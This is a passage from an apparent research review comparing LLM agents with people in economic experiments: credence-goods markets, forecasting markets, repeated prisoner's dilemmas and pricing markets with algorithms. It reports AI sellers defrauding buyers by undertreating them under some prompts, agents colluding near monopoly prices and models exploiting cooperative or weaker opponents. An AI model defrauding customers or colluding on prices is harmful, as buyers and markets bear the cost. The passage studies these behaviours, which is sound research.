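In the credence-goods market, four people who see the same four pairs of prices often choose different sellers, because they weigh prices, past experience and suspicion differently. In the human market without safeguards, 47% of sellers had a customer in any given round. Four copies of GPT-5.1 tend to agree on which offer is best, and only 26% of sellers, about one in four, had a customer. A small difference in price can then move nearly the whole market, which probably helps explain why prices fell so low. A competition authority that simulated such a market to learn how many sellers could survive would get a much lower estimate than it would with human buyers.

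Fraud was also closer to all or nothing among GPT-5.1 sellers than among human sellers. Human sellers undertreated between 36% and 73% of buyers with large problems, depending on the safeguards. GPT-5.1 sellers undertreated between 87% and 100% of these buyers when given no objective or told to maximise their own payoff, and between 0% and 13% when told to be fair or to maximise total income. No prompt produced a mix of honest and dishonest sellers.

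In the forecasting markets, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a separate forecasting rule for each participant. With positive feedback, people fell into two groups. Some started from the last price and added the trend, while others adjusted their own previous forecasts more gradually. None of the GPT agents fell into the first group. LLM agents can therefore match people's average tendency to follow trends while lacking one type of forecaster.

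Henning and colleagues' evidence that LLM agents use less varied strategies than people is weaker than it looks. They measure variety by how much traders' final wealth differs, and report that it differed less among agents. But when the price stays at 14, a share and the same amount of cash have the same expected return, so a trader who buys constantly and one who never trades can expect to finish equally rich. An agent that did nothing for 30 rounds would end with about 674 units on average. When the researchers put all six models in the same markets, every model's average was within about 2.5% of that figure. The narrow spread partly reflects sensible prices, so it is weak evidence that the agents were doing the same thing.

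Mixing different models in one market makes outcomes less uniform. Henning and colleagues ran three mixed markets. Prices stayed near 14 in two, and the third had a noticeable bubble. Saxena and colleagues found that identically set up mixed markets could produce anything from a stable price to repeated bubbles, and that a minority of bubble-prone agents was sometimes enough to start one. Advanced models that had kept prices steady among themselves began to follow trends when grouped with trend-followers. This sometimes earned them higher profits at the expense of less sophisticated agents, and it could make the market more volatile.

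People also switch between forecasting rules according to what has been working, so in this respect a mixed market may resemble a human one more than any single-model market does. But GPT-5 Mini and Gemini are two companies' products, and there is no reason to expect the differences between them to match the differences between two people. Different mixtures of models can lead to a calm market or a bubble, so a researcher must base the proportions on human data from the same kind of market. Lee's 240 groups could provide a small test of whether mixing models reproduces human variation among price-setting sellers, if someone compares how widely prices vary across the mixed groups, the Gemini groups and the original groups of people.

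## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas: people and LLM agents compared

People and LLM agents have played few market experiments under the same rules, and most of those had only one or two treatments. Human data on the repeated prisoner's dilemma are much richer. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people across 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. The game leaves out most features of a market, but it isolates the choice that tacit collusion depends on, which is whether to give up a gain now because of how the other player might respond later.

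### How people play

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a randomly chosen partner for every game. A player earned 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating against a defector, 25 when both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 when both cooperated. The continuation probability δ was 1/2 or 3/4.

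| Reward | δ | Belief needed to cooperate | Cooperation, first game (%) | Cooperation, all games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | Never pays | 34 | 10 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 34 | 26 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 54 | 19 |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 57 | 39 |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.27 | 37 | 61 |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.16 | 57 | 85 |

The cooperation rates are for the first round of each game. The belief column assumes the other player will either play grim trigger or always defect, and gives the lowest probability of grim trigger at which cooperating is worth the risk.

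In their first game, the students did not cooperate more when the game was likely to last longer. Raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 made no difference at two of the three rewards and was associated with less cooperation at the third. Over all games, the same change raised cooperation by 16, 42 and 46 percentage points at the three rewards. The effect of δ also grows with experience in the pooled data. For the payoffs in Roth and Murnighan's experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 13 points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. By the fifteenth game, estimated cooperation has fallen to 20% at the low δ and risen to 81% at the high one.

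Theory permits cooperation in every row of the table except the first, yet experienced cooperation in those five rows ranges from 19% to 85%. The belief column predicts it better. It takes account of the loss from cooperating alone, which Dal Bó and Fréchette write as ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). The threshold for grim trigger, g/(1 + g), ignores this loss because it assumes the other player will cooperate. If the other player is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, cooperating pays only when

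δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

Economists then call cooperation risk dominant. In the pooled data, people playing their fifteenth game cooperated in the first round 63% of the time when cooperation was risk dominant and 20% of the time when it was not.

Chance experiences in one game also affected how people opened the next. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted ten rounds longer, even though they usually had a new partner.

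### Recovering strategies from choices

A strategy is a complete plan for responding to whatever happens. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Experimenters normally see only the moves, and different strategies can produce the same moves until someone defects.

The strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011, partly addresses this by combining each person's choices across many games. The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies. For each person and strategy, a computer works out which choice the strategy prescribes in every round, given the game so far, and counts how many of the person's choices match. The method assumes that people keep to one strategy but sometimes make mistakes.

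Suppose people carry out their intended move 95% of the time, and someone makes 20 choices, of which 19 fit tit-for-tat and 16 fit grim trigger. The probability of those choices is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05 under tit-for-tat and 0.95¹⁶ × 0.05⁴ under grim trigger. Each additional mistake makes the choices 19 times less likely, and grim trigger implies three more mistakes, so the choices are 19³, or about 6,900, times more likely under tit-for-tat.

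For the whole sample, the likelihood is

L = Πᵢ Σₖ φₖ β^(mᵢₖ) (1 − β)^(nᵢ − mᵢₖ),

where φₖ is the share of people using strategy k, β is the probability of carrying out the intended move, nᵢ is the number of choices person i made and mᵢₖ is the number that fit strategy k. The method finds the shares and the value of β that make L as large as possible.

The result depends on which candidate strategies the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out a popular strategy, the method assigns its users to the closest candidate. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked the method by also asking subjects to submit strategies, and the two sets of results broadly agreed.

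Always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger account for most human play. Their combined share is more than half in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports shares, and at least 70% in 11. The mix changes with the incentives. In the 2011 experiment, at δ = 3/4, the estimated shares of always defect and tit-for-tat are 66% and 23% when the reward is 32, but 0% and 55% when it is 48. Unconditional cooperation is rare in nearly every treatment.

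Not all human play fits this list. When Romero and Rosokha (2023) let subjects submit strategies that randomise, most did, but with experience they moved towards the same three strategies.

### Does a longer future make LLM agents cooperate?

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning programs, the trial-and-error learners also used in the pricing experiments. The programs cooperated less than people, especially when cooperation was risky. They also rarely used grim trigger. Many instead used win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy people hardly ever use. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

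*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that the 2023 version of *Algorithmic Cooperation* also included games between two GPT-3.5 agents. The agents cooperated often, and their cooperation rate changed little with the continuation probability or the reward. The continuation probability also had little effect on students playing their first game, but the reward did affect them. They cooperated 34% of the time at the lowest reward and about 57% at the highest.

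GPT-3.5 is now mainly of historical interest, but several later models also respond weakly to the continuation probability. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and Wang used six models from 2024 and early 2025 to repeat a human experiment from Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). Some games continued with a stated probability after each round, and others had a stated number of rounds. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

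| Players | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | Exactly 1 round | Exactly 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 27 | 38 | 10 | 21 |
| Six models pooled | 33 | 38 | 38 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 99 | 38 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 65 | 66 | 25 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 13 | 21 |
| o1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

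At δ = 0.75, the models and the people both cooperate 38% of the time on average. But the models' average includes one model that almost always cooperates and two that almost never do. GPT-4o comes within a percentage point of the human rate, but it cooperates only 5 points more at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0, while people cooperate 28 points more. None of the six models comes close to the human increase.

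The table also includes a test that needs no human data, because a game with a continuation probability of zero is the same as a game with exactly one round. People cooperated 9% of the time under the first description and 10% under the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every game described as having a continuation probability of zero, but in 38% of those described as having one round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future prompts models to cooperate even when no further rounds will follow. That fits the results for the two Claude models and perhaps GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-V3 cooperated slightly more under the one-round description, and the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, defected under both.

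The one-round percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so each is probably based on 32 choices. A ten-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the 62-point gap for Claude 3.5 could not. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs and Zheng and colleagues report only one, so the changes across columns are easier to compare than the levels.

*CoopEval*, a benchmark from April 2026, similarly found that cooperation among LLM agents in repeated games was insensitive to the continuation probability. When agents relied on reputation instead of repeated play, a lower chance of future rounds was associated with more effective cooperation, the opposite of what the incentives imply.

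Some models do react to how likely the game is to end, however. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered LLMs in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Telling the models how likely the game was to end influenced each one differently, according to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents also responded to their discount factor, but it was either 0, which means only the current round matters, or 0.95. A model may respond to that difference without distinguishing between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75.

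Cooperation also varies across providers and model generations, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), so one model's response to the continuation probability may not predict another's well.

Inexperienced people also respond weakly to the continuation probability δ, so these results don't show that LLM agents can't learn the human response. An agent with no record of earlier games is comparable to a person playing for the first time. A fairer test would let agents carry notes through dozens of games, with a new partner each time, and see whether cooperation falls at low δ and rises at high δ. Until that is done, it is more appropriate to compare fresh agents with people in their first game than with the average over a whole session.

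### Retaliation and adjustment

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), found that GPT-4 kept retaliating after a single defection. Some people do this too, and the strategy, called grim trigger, is one of the three main ones people use. Unforgiving play therefore doesn't show that an agent is unlike people. But most human samples also include players who forgive and players who always defect, and many copies of one unforgiving model would not reproduce that mixture.

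OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 seems to play more like tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos applied strategy frequency estimation to its games against people, which had a continuation probability of 0.8, and found that tit-for-tat best described its play in every treatment. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. After a partner defected, it punished for longer than people did. Because the experiment used only one continuation probability, it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would defect when games are likely to end soon, as experienced people learn to do.

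Other models defect when they find an opponent they can exploit. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play against fixed strategies without telling it which one it faced. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers used its internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to each type of opponent. In a game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model became much more likely to defect once it had identified the opponent.

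Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would not do this, because both keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. The model would not count as an unconditional defector either. If a researcher estimated its strategy using the list usually applied to human subjects, the method would still have to assign it to one of the listed strategies, and the estimated strategy shares could resemble those of humans. Including strategies that probe and exploit a partner would reduce this risk.

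Zheng and colleagues tested adjustment more directly with rock-paper-scissors, where players gain nothing by cooperating. The opponents were two programs that each followed a simple rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The first program's rule was to repeat a winning move and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second's was to repeat a losing move and, after a win, switch to the move that loses to the one it had just played. Over 50 rounds, people beat the first program by 2 wins on average and the second by 6.4. LLMs beat the first by 4.5 wins but lost to the second by 6.4.

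People changed their approach to suit the second program, while the models mostly kept the habits they had used against the first. DeepSeek-R1 had almost perfectly matched the textbook solution in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but it lost to the second program by an average of 20 wins. An agent can evidently solve a game whose answer follows from the payoffs and still fail to learn a rival's pattern. Each model played only three matches against each program, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

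### Changing partners

Repetition sustains cooperation only if players can respond to the same partner later. Rematching players with different partners is therefore another good treatment for comparing people with LLM agents, and two studies include human data for it.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open models, some of them several years old, with people who had played 100 rounds with either one partner or changing partners. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 because it closely matched the human average. They tested it on networks where each player's neighbours either stayed the same or changed every round.

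| Players | Same partners (%) | Changing partners (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in pairs | 56.1 | 28.5 | −27.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 93 | 88 | −5 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28 | 50 | +22 |
| People on a regular grid | 36.8 | 29.2 | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 on a regular grid | 29.1 | 23.8 | −5.3 |
| People on an uneven network | 40.5 | 32.2 | −8.3 |
| Llama 4 on an uneven network | 31.4 | 36.1 | +4.7 |

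People cooperated less with changing partners in all three comparisons. Llama 4 reproduced the direction and approximate size of this effect on the grid. On the network where some players had many more neighbours than others, it cooperated more when neighbours changed (36.1%) than when they didn't (31.4%), whereas people cooperated less (32.2% against 40.5%). Its average was still closer to the human average when neighbours changed, so someone checking only the averages would have judged the simulation more accurate in that condition and missed the reversed effect.

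The results for the small models are weaker evidence because they appear to rest on one 100-round game per model and condition, and Gao and Raffo report no statistical tests. Their condition with changing partners also paired an agent with a memory against one without, a situation the human subjects did not face. These flaws make Phi's increase hard to interpret. They matter less for Qwen, which cooperated in all 100 rounds of both conditions and so did not respond to the difference between them.

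Agents that match a human average may still respond to their neighbours differently from people. In the human network experiment, the probability of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of cooperating neighbours, with one line after a player had cooperated and another after a player had defected. On the grid, Llama 4's line after defection sloped the opposite way from people's. After cooperation, its probability of cooperating again was typically about 40 percentage points away from the human figure. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players choosing at random, this error fell to about 26 points. The random players made the simulation noisier and in some ways more human, but the remaining agents still did not respond to their neighbours as people did.

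The evidence on differences between individuals is more favourable to Llama 4 than the paper suggests. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues built a comparison population in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, this population's cooperation rates were closer to people's than Llama 4's were, with an average discrepancy of 0.074 against 0.091. But Llama 4's average differed from the human average by 0.091, which accounts for its whole discrepancy, while the random population had no such gap by design. On the grid with changing neighbours, the gap in averages explains less than half of Llama 4's discrepancy, and there the agents were too alike.

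### Why the studies disagree

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. It used data from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played 121 games with different payoffs. The visitors cooperated 48% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40% of the time, and its cooperation varied across the games in much the same way as theirs. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated 57% of the time on average and was closer to the Nash equilibrium, and Mistral 7B cooperated 72% of the time.

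These games lasted one round, and only some were prisoner's dilemmas. The result is good evidence that a model can respond to payoffs as a group of people does, but it provides no evidence about retaliation, forgiveness or the continuation probability, which have no role in a one-round game.

Two of the models in that study also appear in Gao and Raffo's experiment, with very different results. Llama 3.1 8B resembled people in the one-round games but cooperated far more than people for most of the 100-round game with a fixed partner. Qwen 2.5 7B played close to Nash in the one-round games but cooperated in every round of the 100-round game. Since the models are the same, much of the difference between the studies must come from the game or the prompt.

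The two studies used very different prompts. Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked each model to reason through the game in steps, had a second model filter out answers with faulty logic, and then extracted the choice. When they asked Llama for only a label, its cooperation looked almost random. Gao and Raffo asked for a single letter and told the model that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies". Telling the model to act human was evidently not enough to produce human cooperation rates.

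Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried three models with four ways of obtaining an answer, and could see which of the twelve combinations came closest to the human data. The match may therefore partly reflect the choice of combination, a risk that Li and Ji identified in simulated surveys. Cera Palatsi and colleagues sensibly preregistered predictions for games that nobody had played. If people play those games as Llama predicts, that will be much stronger evidence than the original match.

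The studies also differ in how much of the past agents could see. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues showed agents only the previous round, so an agent could not tell a neighbour's first defection from its fifth. Gao and Raffo showed agents their whole history with a partner when the partner stayed the same, but no such history when partners changed. A researcher could mistake the effect of either design choice for a trait of the model.

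Finally, the studies use different standards to judge whether a model matches people, so "replicates human cooperation" and "does not behave like people" can both be true of the same model. A model can reproduce an average or a pattern across payoffs, as Llama 3.1 does in one-round games, without reproducing the effect of repetition or the differences between individuals.

A researcher who needs only cooperation rates may not need an LLM. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulate players who learn from experience how to play the first round of a game and then react only to the outcome of the previous round. This model predicted human cooperation in new data at least as well as more complicated models and machine learning algorithms. It would be a good minimum standard for LLM agents because it captures the effect of experience, which most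 LLM experiments leave out.

### From two actions to prices and quantities

Firms in a market also face the risk of cooperating alone. In the two-action version of the Cournot market from the first section, g is 1 and ℓ is 68/136, or 0.5. With δ = 0.75, a firm should restrict its output if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival is playing grim trigger. In a Bertrand market with two firms and identical goods, g is also about 1, but ℓ is zero because a firm that keeps its price high and loses every customer earns nothing in that round, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. Trying to collude is therefore less risky when firms set prices, which may help explain why people collude more in those markets.

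Even with only two actions to choose from, experienced people frequently fail to coordinate on the most profitable equilibrium. This also undermines a common assumption in the theory of tacit collusion, since, as Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, economists often assume that firms will coordinate on that equilibrium. An LLM agent that always found the collusive outcome would match this assumption better than it would match human behavior.

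Cooperation rates carry over less well to markets because the prisoner's dilemma presents the collusive choice as one of two options. In a market, agents have to discover that 24.75 units is better for both than 33, and then settle on it without speaking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect cooperation in Zheng and colleagues' games doesn't show that it could find the monopoly price. High prices in a market can also come from poor search or slow adjustment, which wouldn't produce cooperation in a game with two labelled choices.

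Cooperation and defection are also harder to tell apart in markets. A firm that cuts its price by 2% could be cheating, experimenting or responding to a change in demand. An agent as unforgiving as GPT-4 could start a long price war over a rival's experiment, while a more tolerant agent could let a rival undercut it for many rounds. Strategies are harder to estimate too, because the researcher must decide how large a price cut counts as a defection and how large a response counts as punishment.

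The prisoner's dilemma has no customers, so joint cooperation is good for everyone in the game, whereas a high price in an oligopoly benefits the sellers at the buyers' expense. A model that tends to choose outcomes that are good for everyone might cooperate in the dilemma but compete hard once the prompt mentions buyers. These experiments cannot rule that out, because none of them includes anyone whom cooperation would harm.

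With more than two firms, a seller usually can't punish one rival without hurting the others, because all of them face the same lower price. The network experiment is closer to this situation than a two-player game is, since each person had to choose one action for all neighbours at once. Llama 4's average in that experiment was similar to people's, but its responses were very different. That mismatch is probably a better warning about using LLM agents to study markets with three or more sellers than any cooperation rate from a two-player game.

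## Experiments in which people face algorithms

Most of the comparisons so far are between groups of people and groups of LLM agents. Even when the groups get similar results, we can't tell what would happen if a member of one joined the other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), for example, 216 people and several LLMs played bargaining games under identical conditions. The two groups achieved similar total gains from trade but used different strategies, so a person bargaining with an LLM could do better or worse than we'd expect from either group's results.

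Mixed experiments put people and machines in the same game. People might play differently because they know a rival is a machine. The outcome might also change because the machine plays differently from the person it replaced, whatever the others believe about it. To separate these effects, a researcher has to vary what people know about the rival independently of how it plays.

The two main pricing experiments in which people face algorithms used programs much simpler than LLMs. The experiments that used LLMs had people play a prisoner's dilemma and a guessing game. None of these experiments put people and LLM agents in the same oligopoly.

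### Self-taught programs in a market with people

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, studied markets of two and three firms with every possible mix of people and programs. In each round, 60 simulated buyers each bought one unit at the lowest price if it was no higher than 4. Firms had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The monopoly price was 4, and Werner used the Nash price of 1 as the competitive benchmark. Participants played three games with different partners, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round.

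The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. They learned by playing one another in simulations and stopped learning before they played against people. For the mixed markets, Werner chose a program that was profitable, hard to exploit and able to resume cooperation after a price cut. Participants knew which firms used it but not how it worked.

| Sellers | Average market price | Collusion index |
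|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Two programs | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| Three people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| Three programs | 2.26 | 0.42 |

With two firms, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference, but replacing both brought the price almost to the monopoly level. With three firms, a single program seems to have made the market more competitive, though the comparison has only seven independent groups on each side and falls short of the usual significance level (p = 0.07). The average price in markets of three people rose with experience, from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third. By then it no longer differed significantly from the average price in markets of three programs.

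The program's strategy helps explain these results. It charged 4 if, in the previous round, every firm had charged 4 or every firm had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1. This is a version of win-stay-lose-shift, and a person who works it out can exploit it by alternating between 3 and 1. Against two programs, alternating earns 180 in one round and 20 in the next, an average of 100, while always charging 4 earns 80 a round. Against one program, alternating averages 105, less than the 120 from always charging 4. Werner estimates that by the last game, 61% of people facing one program always cooperated, compared with 48% of those facing two. About 29% alternated in each case, even though this earned more than cooperating only against two programs.

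With two people and one program, a single price cut was hard to undo. After a cut, the program charged 1 until all three firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then it went back to 4. Unless both people also charged 4 in the round when it went back, the program returned to 1. A person who raised their price alone kept the program at 1, because all three firms had to charge 1 before it would raise its price. Most pairs never coordinated.

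Werner also had one person face two more complicated programs that people could not exploit. The person's best reply to these programs was to charge the monopoly price, yet prices were lower than with the simpler program. People may have found the complicated rules too hard to work out.

### A program that raised prices

In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) found that adding one simple program to a three-firm market could raise prices. Their 309 participants chose between a high price and a low one. Each firm earned 800 per round if all three charged the high price and 480 if all three charged the low price. If only one firm charged the low price, it earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing.

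The program was a version of tit-for-tat for three players. It charged the high price in the first round, and then did so with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals that had charged the high price in the previous round. Participants knew whether a program was present in half of the sessions, and knew only that there was a 50% chance of one in the other half. The table shows how often firms charged the high price in rounds 6 to 19.

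| Sellers | What participants knew | First game (%) | Third game (%) | All three games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50% chance of a program | 12 | 22 | 19 |
| Two people, one program | 50% chance of a program | 11 | 51 | 34 |
| Three people | No program | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Two people, one program | One program | 16 | 38 | 28 |

These figures include the program's own choices, but the four conditions rank in the same order when Normann and Sternberg count only people's choices. The program had no clear effect in the first game. In the third, it significantly raised the share of high prices, by about 19 percentage points across both information conditions. Over all three games, the increase was significant among participants who were unsure about the program but not among those who knew. The difference between these two increases was not significant, so the results don't show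 that knowing cancelled the effect.

Participants misunderstood how the program behaved. After the last game, Normann and Sternberg paid those who were unsure whether their market included a program to estimate the probability that it did. The average answer was 58% in markets without a program and 46% in markets with one. Participants seem to have taken failed cooperation as a sign of a program, although the program made cooperation more likely. The firm that used the program earned less than its rivals, so each firm would prefer a rival to adopt it first.

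The two programs' strategies may explain why one seems to have lowered prices and the other raised them. If only one of the two people charged the high price, tit-for-tat still joined in half the time, whereas Werner's program required both people to act together. The markets also differed, with six possible prices in one and two in the other. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a theoretical paper, finds that a single person using a simple pricing rule among AI sellers can bring the price down, though not always to the competitive level. Predicting an algorithm's effect on a market therefore requires knowing its strategy and who else is selling.

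### Playing the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos provide the most detailed evidence on people playing against an LLM. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.8. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

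Three groups knew they were playing an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of the previous ones. One group could not chat with it, another had three minutes of chat before each game, and the third had two minutes before every round. A fourth group played other people, with 40 seconds of chat before every round.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Participant cooperated (%) | Both cooperated (%) |
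|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before play | 72 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85 | 83 |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 76 | 69 |

A single conversation had almost as much effect as repeated ones. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further chat added little because GPT-5.2 was already so cooperative that there were few disputes to settle. They followed the design of a human experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which cooperation was 79% with one chat and 90% with chat before every round. However, players in that experiment saw the wrong action 10% of the time, so they had more misunderstandings to clear up.

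People also wrote to GPT-5.2 differently than they wrote to each other. Messages between people had a median length of two words and never mentioned punishment, while about a fifth of people's messages before games with GPT-5.2 set out a rule for the whole game. In the games with GPT-5.2, players almost always kept promises to cooperate, but when the other player defected, they carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

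With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (p = 0.051). The gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games and was no longer close to significant. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while the other two played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect the location to matter, because the two laboratories recruit similar students. Location is very unlikely to explain the 35-point effect of chat, but both location and the longer chats with GPT-5.2 could account for some of the 8-point gap.

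The difference in strategy may be larger than the difference in average cooperation rates. Anwar and Georgalos used strategy frequency estimation, explained in the previous section, with six candidate strategies. The table shows each strategy's estimated share of participants, in percent.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
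| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Punish for two rounds | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |

With chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, but its estimated share against GPT-5.2 was zero. Always cooperating was the most common strategy against GPT-5.2, although strategies that punish defection still made up 54% of the total, compared with about 80% against a person.

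Anwar and Georgalos warn that high cooperation makes these strategies hard to tell apart, since all of them except "always defect" look the same until someone defects. Only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and chat before every round came after a defection, compared with 28.5% of rounds between people. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically strong, but the 25-point difference in unconditional cooperation has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 52 points. A researcher could test whether people are more forgiving towards GPT-5.2 by making it defect at a chosen moment and comparing their responses with those to a person who defected.

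### Expecting an LLM to be rational

People's expectations about LLMs can affect their choices before they have seen an LLM play. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) tested this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* with a beauty contest, a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone chose 50, the target would be 33, so a player who expects this should choose a lower number. Repeating the argument leads to the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 0.

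Each of the 72 students played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, without learning the results in between. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the LLMs. The share choosing 0 was 4.2% against people and 15.3% against the LLMs. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the LLMs, six said that the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

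Both LLMs actually chose 50. The mistake did not lose these students the game, because any number below 50 wins against two players who choose 50. But in a pricing game, a seller who wrongly expected an LLM to compete hard could start a price war.

The students always faced the LLMs last, so practice may explain some of the change. Without the one session that began with the matching game against people, the difference in averages falls from 6 to about 4 points and is no longer significant. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, are now very old, and people's expectations may have changed since the experiment in April 2024.

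### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes this "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding. People are also more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the penalty is clearest when people play only once and can't talk. In these games, people expect a machine to cooperate as much as a person would, yet they cooperate less with it themselves. They don't seem to distrust the machine more, which suggests that they care less about its payoff than about a person's.

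In a repeated game, participants who feel nothing for the machine may still cooperate with it out of self-interest. A participant who defects against a cooperating GPT-5.2 gains 7 points in that round, but earns 13 points less in each later round of joint defection than under joint cooperation.

However, repetition alone doesn't always remove the penalty. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues still found it when nearly 2,000 people played a repeated public goods game, in which contributions to a common fund benefit the whole group. Letting players either reward or punish one another increased cooperation with supposed machines, but the penalty disappeared only when players could do both.

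Communication alone is not always enough either. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas with communication against LLM agents with selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. GPT-5.2's conditional cooperation may have had a similar effect in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, because it gave participants a cooperative partner and a reason not to exploit it. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise concludes that behaviour, rather than identity, drives cooperation in mixed groups.

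Anwar and Georgalos's data can't show whether there is a penalty without chat, because no pairs of people in their experiment played without it. They see signs of one in how often participants defected on a cooperative AI. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person almost always defected first. But people also defect on cooperative people. One treatment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment allows a rough comparison, because cooperation was about equally risky there, judged by how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate. People in that treatment cooperated in the opening round 37% of the time in their first game and 61% of the time over the whole session. Participants facing GPT-5.2 without chat did so 58% of the time over seven games, so there is no sign of a large penalty.

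The penalty may also depend on who receives the machine's earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), an online experiment with 1,198 people, found that participants were more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew a person would receive its payoff. Werner's experiment and Normann and Sternberg's both paid the program's profits to a participant who made no decisions. This may have reduced any machine penalty, but it also makes the experimental markets more realistic, since a company's pricing software earns money for its owners.

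### What one replacement does to a market

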